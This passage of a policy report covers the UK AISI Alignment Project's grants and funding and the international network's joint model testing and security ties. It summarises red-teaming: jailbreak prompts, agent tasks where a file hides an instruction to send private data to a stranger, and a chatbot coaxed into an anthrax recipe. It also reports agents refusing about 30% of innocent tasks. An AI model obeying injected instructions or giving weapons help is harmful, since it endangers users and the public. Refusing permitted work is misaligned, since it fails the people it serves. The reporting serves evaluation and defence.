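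Grantees can also receive cloud computing and credits for using AI models. Their sponsor at UK AISI typically has a call with them once a month. These calls could help an economist who has never trained a model more than a slightly larger grant would, because the sponsor can point out early that a theory assumes something false about how models work.

### The first grants

UK AISI had planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November 2025. On 27 November, its chief scientist announced that about 100 of the proposals were very promising but that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short (Irving 2025). OpenAI pledged $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) on 19 February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The government announced the 60 projects the next day, at the close of the AI Impact Summit in India. By then,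 the fund had raised another £12 million in all.

The first 60 projects received an average of £450,000 each if UK AISI and its partners spent the whole £27 million on them, and less if they kept some back for a second round. They probably kept little back, because the institute described the £27 million as "available" in February and later wrote on its website that more than £27 million had been awarded. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the new money, enough for about 12 projects at £450,000 each.

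The awards seem to have been larger than Irving expected in November. Adding his estimated shortfall to the original £15 million gives £28 million to £32 million for about 100 proposals, or roughly £300,000 each. The funders eventually had almost that much and supported 60. They may have judged the rest too weak after a full review, or the best proposals may have been expensive ones.

### What the grantees study

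UK AISI described three projects in detail. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where information on the web comes from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate facts from opinions. Another pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, though this will help only if the words reflect what the components actually compute. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should leave it with fewer goals of its own to hide.

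LawZero's grant also raises a conflict of interest, since Bengio advises the fund. UK AISI's rules require reviewers to consider such conflicts from the first stage, but the grant announcement did not explain how they handled this one. Some overlap between advisers and grantees is hard to avoid in a field with few senior researchers. A short public note on who recused themselves would address most of the concern.

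Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead an economics project that uses mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that guide self-interested participants to a good result, and information design, the study of what each participant should know. Part of their work concerns memory. Developers can build AI agents that forget on command, which people can't do. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's highest acceptable price after a negotiation can't use it against the customer next time. The project may be more useful for writing rules about AI agents than for changing the models.

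Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Many sets of weights can perform well in training, and developers can't easily predict which one they will get. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it at a larger scale and try to steer training towards better-aligned solutions. The steering is the riskiest step, because a predictable optimiser doesn't necessarily provide a way to tell aligned solutions from misaligned ones.

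UK AISI's descriptions of these projects cover plans, not results. Each grantee must submit a final report, but a 24-month project that started in February 2026 will run until early 2028. Until then, the number of applications is a better measure of demand for grants than of progress on alignment.

### The missing second round

When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the first grants, it said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect this. But by 13 August, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's website, said that applications were closed and that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

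The institute gave no reason there. Money is one possible explanation, because a second round needed new pledges if the first used up nearly all of the £27 million.

A shortage of staff may also have affected the second round. In June 2026, *Sequent* (Irving et al., 2026) announced a new non-profit that aims to study alignment with more theory than the companies use. Irving founded it with others, including Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, who came from the UK AISI team that had run the Alignment Project. More of that team planned to follow. Their departure left fewer people to read hundreds of outlines and advise 60 sets of grantees. But the founders did not link their move to the second round, and Irving had said he was leaving for family reasons and would continue to advise the institute. 80,000 Hours, the careers advice organisation, has since introduced him as chief scientist of an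 alignment organisation called Resolution, probably the same venture under a new name.

The cancellation matters most to people who had planned on future funding rounds. UK AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for those rounds. A university also takes a risk when it hires someone for a two-year project with no follow-up grant expected. If governments want professors to move into alignment research, smaller annual rounds would probably attract more of them than one large round at an unpredictable time.

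### Other ways to fund research

ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, backs the Alignment Project and runs its own programme, Safeguarded AI. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include experts in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. Others study how such tools could work in society.

ARIA divided its Safeguarded AI programme into technical areas and opened calls for different parts of the work. It set no upper limit on bids for one area but asked applicants to consider the area's total budget, according to its *Clarification questions* (2024). ARIA covers the full cost of a project, according to its *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 proposal guidelines*. Dividing the work this way suits a research plan whose parts have to fit together. The Alignment Project spreads its money over many unrelated ideas, so it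 loses less if any one of them fails.

CIFAR handles the research grants for the Canadian AISI. Both organisations also support the Alignment Project, so Canadian public money reaches researchers through programmes in Canada and London.

Private funders offer similar grants with fewer steps. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures planned to give about $10 million for work on how middle powers can help make AI safe. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) promised final decisions within eight weeks, whereas the Alignment Project took more than five months from its deadline to its public announcement. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered smaller awards, in credits for the company's Tinker service.

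| Scheme | Support per project | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK AISI and UKRI) | Up to £200,000 | 20 seed grants to protect society's systems |
| Challenge Fund (UK AISI) | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and non-profits, in any eligible country |
| Alignment Project (UK AISI and partners) | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | Companies may apply; terms vary by funder |
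| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | No upper limit in one 2024 call | Separate calls for parts of one programme; full costs |
| Middle powers call (Astralis and Macroscopic) | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million | Private money; about $10 million in total |
| Safety research grants (Thinking Machines Lab) | Up to $50,000 | Credits for research on open-weight models |

### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI provided a fifth of the money in a fund run by an institute that tests OpenAI's models. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, so the companies' total share is probably higher than a fifth. Critics could worry that the companies will steer the research towards their own interests, or that the institute will be more lenient with its donors.

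OpenAI wrote that its money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects that the fund can support. The timing supports this, since UK AISI had set the questions and reviewed the outlines months before OpenAI's pledge. OpenAI also paid through Renaissance Philanthropy, which helped administer the grant. However, UK AISI lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, and Transformer noted in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) that one of the fund's advisers, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic deserves at least as much scrutiny, because it was already a partner when the fund opened. Nothing published so far shows that either company changed a decision. The simplest safeguard would be a public record of who pays for each project and which advisers stepped aside.

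The risk to the institute's tests seems smaller. OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than a tenth of UK AISI's estimated annual budget, and it pays for outside research. If OpenAI withdrew the money, about a dozen research teams would lose funding, but the institute could still pay its testers. Losing access to OpenAI's models would hurt the institute far more, and that risk would exist even if OpenAI had never given any money.

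Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) also raised the question of digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on, in its headline. All four large technology companies in the fund are American. Grantees who run experiments on Amazon's computers or companies' models depend on those firms, and the White House showed in September 2026 how quickly access can become a political matter. If grantees lost access, teams running large experiments might have to stop, though mathematicians could continue without the computing credits.

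There is a good case for taking the money anyway. The companies profit from the technology and help create its risks, so it seems fair for them to pay for some of the research. Without OpenAI's money, the fund would probably have supported fewer than 50 projects, or taxpayers would have had to cover the difference.

### Small sums and overlapping funders

Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, questioned whether spending on safety can keep up with the industry's growth. When the fund opened, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that £15 million "doesn't seem huge" and was presumably less than one large philanthropy spent on AI safety in a year. The fund has grown since, but Sequent alone hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, about three to four times the fund's total.

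A small fund can be useful if it pays for cheap research. An economist working on a theory mainly needs time, and £450,000 buys a lot of it. The same sum would pay for much less work by a team testing a new optimiser on large models. The fund is therefore best suited to finding ideas, and others with more computing power will have to test them on frontier models.

It is also unclear whether money is the main shortage. Irving's funding gap in November 2025 suggests it was, at least for grants. A few months later, he and his co-founders wrote that a lack of experienced researchers to start new teams was one of the constraints on spending. Both can be true, because many professors can use a grant but far fewer people can build a new research organisation. Governments could therefore probably expand grants faster than they could found new institutes.

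Overlap between funders is a weaker objection. UKRI and ARIA both have their own research programmes, and a researcher could waste weeks writing similar proposals for each. The Alignment Project reduces this duplication by letting one application reach several funders. UK AISI also encouraged unsuccessful applicants for its earlier grants to try the new fund, and applicants had to declare other funding. Some overlap is also useful, because two teams that test the same safety method independently can catch each other's mistakes, and researchers can apply elsewhere when a funder cancels a round.

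### Whether a testing body should give grants

The AI Security Institute's mission includes alignment. Its testers see how models fail, which helps them spot proposals that address real problems. OpenAI said it chose the institute for its experience with grants and its large pool of reviewed proposals.

The main drawback is the staff time required. If each of the 60 projects has one call a month, the institute's scientists have about three calls every working day, on top of reading reports. They could spend that time testing models, and having too little time to test models before release is already one of the institute's biggest problems.

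Grants could also make the institute less impartial. Suppose a company adopts a safety method that a grantee developed with the institute's help, and then claims the method makes its new model safe. The institute would have to judge an idea it had chosen, paid for and improved. Keeping the research sponsor off the selection panel prevents a conflict when the institute awards the grant, but the institute needs a similar rule for the later test.

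Canada's division of labour looks better for this reason. A hub can suggest questions and have its scientists advise, while a research funder handles applications, contracts and payments. UKRI helped run the Systemic AI Safety Grants and could do the same for a new alignment fund. The hub would still lose expertise if its alignment team left, but the funder could open the next round on time.

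## How hubs of several countries test models together

Joint testing requires governments to work together more closely than supporting research through a shared grant fund does. The hubs test models together mainly through the Network, whose members published results from three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

### Members, meetings and the change of name

As of July 2026 the Network had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as continuing the statement of intent that leaders had signed in Seoul that May. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but are not members, while Kenya joined without having signed. India has a hub but does not belong to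 the Network.

Members meet about twice a year, often alongside a big AI research conference, where they can also talk to academics and companies. They met in Paris in February 2025, Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026. They were also due to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. Most of their published work is about testing. One exception is a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, which Australia and Canada led, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

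The members confirmed the Network's new name in San Diego, and the British government announced it on 9 December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with AI. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The two founding hubs had already dropped "safety" from their own names, so the new name was probably easier for them to promote at home. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American agency NIST described its aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

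The new name does describe the work fairly well. The members had concentrated on testing methods from their first exercise.

The UK also became Network Coordinator in December 2025. UK AISI promised to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance during 2026, and the guidance appeared in July. The announcement gave the coordinator no authority over the other members, so the job seems to be mostly organising and drafting.

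### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean hubs tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Good models already scored close to the maximum on both. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) explained that this didn't matter because the teams wanted to learn about the process of testing together.

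For the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and let it write out its reasoning before it answered. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet the Americans measured an accuracy of 96.4% and the Singaporeans 89.9%.

The teams then shared code and logs and read the transcripts together. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their programs extracted its final answer in different ways. A model that runs out of space before it states its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning is right. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

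| Hub | Maths, first result | Maths, after the fix | Reading | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

The reading scores differed by even more, this time because the American team had chosen to spend extra time improving its prompt. Both scores are correct, but the American score is probably closer to the best the model could do, while the British score may be closer to what a casual user would get.

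The American hub also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had written all their worked examples in English, which may have hurt its performance in other languages. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

### The multilingual exercise of 2025

Singapore and Japan led the next exercise, which tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The members presented the first results in Paris in February 2025 and released a full report in June. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

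The full English set had 699 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes, privacy violations or breaches of copyright, and others were jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A third model graded each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, and then people at the members' hubs who spoke the language graded it too. If the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

People judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Both models usually did slightly worse in languages other than English. Acceptance was lowest for jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Privacy results were worse in English than in some other languages, which surprised the testers. Both models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models perform.

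The comparison between human and automatic graders has held up better. They disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the automatic grader accepted a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, the user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automatic grader accepted the reply because of the warning, but the human grader thought the detailed reply encouraged the user to go ahead.

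Local law also affected the grades. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model would have been wrong to refuse there.

The UK led a separate cybersecurity strand. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, and on about 13,000 French prompts, with ten attempts at each. Korea and Japan translated material so that members could compare results across languages. This time the members agreed on their prompts in advance and all used Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports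 that this made the review faster and saved the work of reconciling results afterwards.

### The July 2025 exercise on AI agents

Nine of the ten members took part in the third exercise, which dealt with AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the members' largest exercise up to then. The US is not on the list of participants, although the testers used an American version of Cybench.

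Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. The agents used simulated tools, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. In a third group, the agent had to notice a risk by itself, such as a password in a list of tweets the user asked it to post.

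The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one about 23%. Not every failure involved harmful behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, on some tasks, if it couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the innocent tasks.

The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but left it half finished because they couldn't operate the translated tools. The team therefore expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

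Automatic grading was harder than in the chatbot tests. Depending on the language, one grading model disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than people. People also disagreed with one another, for instance about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The larger model's overall English score is 57% in the Canadian team's analysis and 60% in the French team's, perhaps because the teams treated unclassifiable cases differently.

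For the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 mostly easier tasks. They started from a shared set-up and changed one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

Several settings mattered less than one might expect. Rewording the agents' instructions had no clear effect. Agents without their tool for running Python programs usually ran Python from the command line instead, though this took many more steps. One model hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit barely helped because the model was mostly repeating itself.

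Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's. Seah and colleagues call the affected model "Model E" in their results but "Model F" in their closing recommendations, presumably by mistake.

Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Agents could often work around such faults, so a better model might have succeeded, but a faulty test did not measure hacking skill alone.

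### Why two hubs get different scores

Hubs in two countries that test the same model on the same tasks may still run different copies of it. Companies that host open-weight models sometimes compress the weights to save memory, which can change the model's answers. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), members of the NAAIMES network advise testers to record the host and to check early results against the developer's published scores.

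Each hub then writes a prompt around the task, and a better prompt can raise the score by several points, as the pilot's reading test showed. The hub also chooses sampling settings, such as the temperature and a cut-off that stops the model from choosing very unlikely words. One of the two agents had stricter cut-offs, which probably explains why higher temperatures hardly affected it. Even at a temperature of zero, a model isn't fully repeatable, because the way a host groups requests can still change the answers.

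An agent also needs tools, time and a token limit. If one hub's sandbox can download files and the other's can't, the second hub will record failures caused by its sandbox rather than by the model.

The number of attempts can make an even bigger difference. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. On tasks like this, a hub that counts any success will report about 97%, while a hub that averages over attempts will report about 30%. On Intercode, each model solved about half of the tasks in only some of its attempts, so the counting rule would have changed the result a lot.

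Translation adds its own errors. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent will look for someone who isn't there. Other changes are deliberate. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money, which Indian users would recognise. This makes the task more realistic but also slightly different.

Finally, the hub grades the replies. A program may mark a correct answer wrong because it is in an unexpected format, and two grading models may grade a borderline reply differently. Errors at different stages can also cancel out, so two hubs can get the same score without having run the same test.

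### When a gap may be chance

Some gaps need no explanation at all. Take an invented case in which two hubs give the same model 100 tasks each, and one reports a score of 60% and the other 52%. Each score is an estimate, like an opinion poll, because another 100 tasks of the same kind would have produced a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how large such chance differences typically are. For the gap between two independent scores, it is

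√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points. The observed gap of 8 points is only slightly bigger. If the two set-ups were equally good, a gap of at least 8 points would still appear about one time in four.

If each hub ran about 300 tasks, the standard error would fall to 4 points, and a gap of 8 points would be just large enough to take seriously. The hubs would need about 600 tasks each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

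Two hubs can learn more from 100 tasks if they use the same ones and compare the results task by task. Suppose their results match on 88 tasks. Of the other 12, the model succeeds only at the first hub on ten and only at the second on two. The success rates differ by 8 points, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The hubs also know which 12 tasks' transcripts to read first.

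Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones. In the agent exercise, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks measure a model's performance on those tasks fairly precisely, but not its performance on others.

In the pilot, the British and American reading scores were 9.4 points apart, almost 20 times the standard error, so chance can't explain the difference. Their maths scores were 1.6 points apart, about twice the standard error, which is borderline. In the agent exercise, the two agents' combined score was 3 points lower in Hindi than in English, but the standard error of that gap is about 4 points, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the languages.

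A standard error also covers only chance. Singapore's first maths score would have been too low even with ten times as many problems.

### What the members agreed in February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement on evaluation and five open questions, as reported in MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). The full list is in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members did not link the points to particular exercises, but each addresses a problem they had run into.

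| Point of agreement | A problem from the exercises |
|---|---|
| Decide what the evaluation is for before running it | Pilot teams put different amounts of effort into the reading prompt, and their scores differed by almost 10 points |
| Describe methods so that others can repeat the test | Pilot teams had to exchange code and logs to explain their maths scores |
| Choose settings that suit the type of evaluation | Higher temperature hurt one agent and hardly affected the other |
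| Check quality, for example by reading transcripts | A wrong file name caused four of ten attempts to fail |
| Report each evaluation separately | A single pass rate combined harmful requests, hidden instructions and innocent tasks |
| Make the main findings clear to non-specialists | The recommendations on agents named the wrong model |
| Strengthen validity, with realistic set-ups and estimates of uncertainty | Small samples, and agents that noticed they were in a simulation |
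| Consider other languages and cultures | A copyright test was invalid under Canadian law |

Most of the rules the ten governments agreed on are ordinary scientific practice, but the hubs had broken several of them themselves. For example, the multilingual and fraud results came mostly from a single run per language. An agreed list also gives a small hub something to cite when a minister wants a score quickly.

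The members had not settled whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, what to test first on a limited budget, how much to publish, how flexible a standard report should be, or how to test a whole AI product instead of the model inside it. By July, Singapore, Canada and France had each published a paper on one of these questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France advised testers with few resources to start with a quick, cheap test and do more detailed testing only if they find something.

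The July 2026 guidance turned the eight points into instructions. It builds on a draft from NIST and is meant for outside firms and organisations that test models for governments and businesses. The members now say that testers should always grade replies in the same way, but may prompt each model differently to find out how well it can perform at its best. They also warn against adjusting prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score, because a prompt can fit those tasks too closely. As a starting point, they suggest using 70% to 80% of the tasks to adjust prompts and keeping the rest for the final test.

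That split works badly for small tests. Cybench has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would remain, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of 14 to 18 percentage points. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and say the absolute number of tasks matters more.

The bigger limitation is that the guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what models know and can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. Work in these areas makes up much of what UK AISI does with frontier models. Members said in Seoul that they would next work on further guidance, especially on agents.

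### Comparable evidence or shared habits

If the Network produced fully comparable evidence, an Australian official could rely on a British score without repeating the test. The pilot came close to this for school maths, where the three hubs ended up with scores within two points of one another. But the pilot was the only exercise designed mainly to compare hubs running the same tests. Singapore ran most of the multilingual and fraud tests for everyone, although Japan and Australia repeated some of the multilingual ones. In the cybersecurity strand of the agent exercise, the three hubs that ran the tests each varied different settings.

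This division of labour saves money, but it gives the hubs fewer chances to find out that they disagree. So far the Network has mainly produced shared practices, such as using common software, recording settings, reading transcripts and checking automatic graders against human graders. These practices are useful because a hub with good records can trace an odd score to its cause. Others have started to use the work too. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, links to the multilingual report.

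A better check would be to repeat the pilot every year with an agent and a recent open-weight model. Each hub would run the whole test before seeing the others' results. Most members could probably do this if they used a modest number of tasks and compared results task by task.

Capacity is very uneven, though. Only three hubs ran the pilot. Singapore and the UK supplied the main testing software and led both strands of the agent exercise, so the Network would struggle without either. Smaller members have contributed what larger ones lack, above all languages. Kenya, for example, wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but it is not on Australia's list of attendees at the Vancouver meeting where members discussed the results.

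The US has contributed unevenly. Hersey (November 2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether doubts about the American hub's future could hamper cooperation. The hub stayed in the Network and hosted the San Diego meeting, but did not take part in the agent exercise.

The exercises also have little to do with unreleased models, since every model that the members named was already public. Earlier in November 2024, before the Network's launch, the British and American hubs had published results from testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, but they ran "separate but complementary" tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Hubs have therefore tended to run either similar tests on public models or different tests on new ones. The second approach covers more risks in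 a short time, which makes sense when a launch is days away, but nobody checks the most important scores by repeating the tests.

No member has to act on a result, and if a model did badly, every member except the EU could only ask the developer to fix it. In February 2025 the members warned readers not to treat the scores as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release. They named the two models in the multilingual exercise but didn't say which did worse, and they didn't name the agents. This probably made it easier to publish honest results about method, but a company choosing between the two agents could not have found out which one failed three-quarters of its tasks.

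## How national security shapes the hubs

The Network's joint exercises used public models and mostly harmless tasks, so the hubs could compare results fairly freely. But a hub can't write or grade tests for weapons and serious cyberattacks well without knowledge that states keep secret, which it usually gets from security agencies. Those agencies need the hubs too, because few intelligence officers know how to find out what a new AI model can do. This exchange makes hubs more useful to their own governments, but it also restricts what they can tell one another. In September 2026 it became clear that one country's security officials could keep another country's hub from testing new models.

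### What hubs and security agencies offer each other

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express, describes four UK AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but after thousands of automated prompts it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Anyone could see that the safeguards had failed, but only someone who knows the process could judge how much the recipe would help a terrorist. A model that repeats a common beginner's mistake is less dangerous than one that corrects it. A list of those mistakes would help a terrorist, so governments have good reason to keep it secret.

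Intelligence agencies know which weaknesses foreign hackers exploit and which defences stop them. With their help, a hub can build a simulated network that resembles a real target and use it for cyber tests.

The agencies get technical judgement in return. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance and biological weapons, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. MI5 can investigate who has this interest, but it needs people who test models to judge whether AI would help those actors.

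UK AISI employs weapons inspectors and codebreakers, and its interim director in May 2026 came from GCHQ. Its cyber researchers draw on expertise from the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps protect British networks. The institute also works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, according to Silicon Republic's *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus* (2025).

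The British government announced a separate Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with £8.22 million of initial funding. GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the defence laboratory, UK AISI and several universities take part. The new laboratory studies how AI changes the threat from hostile states and how to defend against it, while UK AISI mostly studies what companies' new models can do.

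The American hub's parent, NIST, is a civilian measurement agency, so the hub has to look elsewhere in government for secret knowledge. In November 2024 the Commerce Department announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by the hub. Its members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, and included ten national laboratories. The hub could therefore ask weapons scientists to judge a model's answers without hiring them.

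Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept this security work in the mandate when he renamed the hub in June 2025. He told it to lead "unclassified" evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security and to develop methods with the defence and intelligence agencies. The word "unclassified" suggests that other agencies, which rarely publish anything, run the most sensitive tests.

Close ties to security officials can also stop a hub from publishing. In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the American hub to stop releasing its model assessments, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on The Wall Street Journal. They acted amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. President Trump had just signed an executive order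 on a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to models up to 30 days before a wider release. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the hub was already doing.

Security concerns justify withholding a recipe or a method of attack. They are a weaker reason to withhold every assessment, since UK AISI publishes success rates without the details that would help an attacker.

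### What changed when "safety" left the names

*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* announced UK AISI's new name on 14 February 2025. Kyle said the name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said the institute's scientists were researching chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and threats to human control, "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

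The change increased the focus on crime the most. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) listed fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. The focus on defence also increased, through the partnership with the defence laboratory.

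When the UK government rebranded its AI institute, it said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. But ministers did not limit the institute's work to misuse by criminals and hostile states. In a statement to Parliament on 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government said that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and promised to share the institute's research with allies.

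Critics disliked the change for different reasons. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI benefit society, said the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". He pointed out that Britain had also just declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, was more worried about the defence partnership. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the institute interpreted the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses of their own.

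When the government announced the new name, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute's later work mostly supports him. It launched the Alignment Project five months after the renaming, and it has since published research on political persuasion and sycophancy. Birtwhistle has a better case on bias, because someone who loses a job to a biased screening program can expect little help from UK AISI. AI Now's concern is harder for outsiders to check, since much defence work is secret.

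The American change in June 2025 went further in some ways. Lutnick told the hub to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This wording favours work on misuse by people over work on loss of control, which is hard to demonstrate before it happens. The hub also gained a commercial task, opposing burdensome foreign rules, which has no equivalent in Kyle's speech.

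### What can be shared with whom

A government that treats its hub's work as a matter of national security must decide what foreign partners may see. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a method for the two oldest hubs. Officials would first ask whether sharing information with the Network would build trust, help other hubs do their work or bring members closer to agreement.

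If it would, they also ask whether it includes sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are clearly no, the hub shares the information with the whole Network by default. If either is clearly yes, the hub keeps it from the Network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. Officials decide uncertain cases one by one.

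| Thurnherr's group | Examples | Main benefit of sharing | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running a hub | More hubs can run good tests, and companies face fewer conflicting demands | Low |
| "Gray area" | Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts, results for models already released | Hubs avoid repeating work and agree more about what models can do | Attackers could learn how to draw out dangerous skills, and developers might object |
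| "High trust" | Test results and model access before release, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Partners could prepare earlier | Rivals could catch up, thieves could learn companies' weak points, and developers could stop cooperating |

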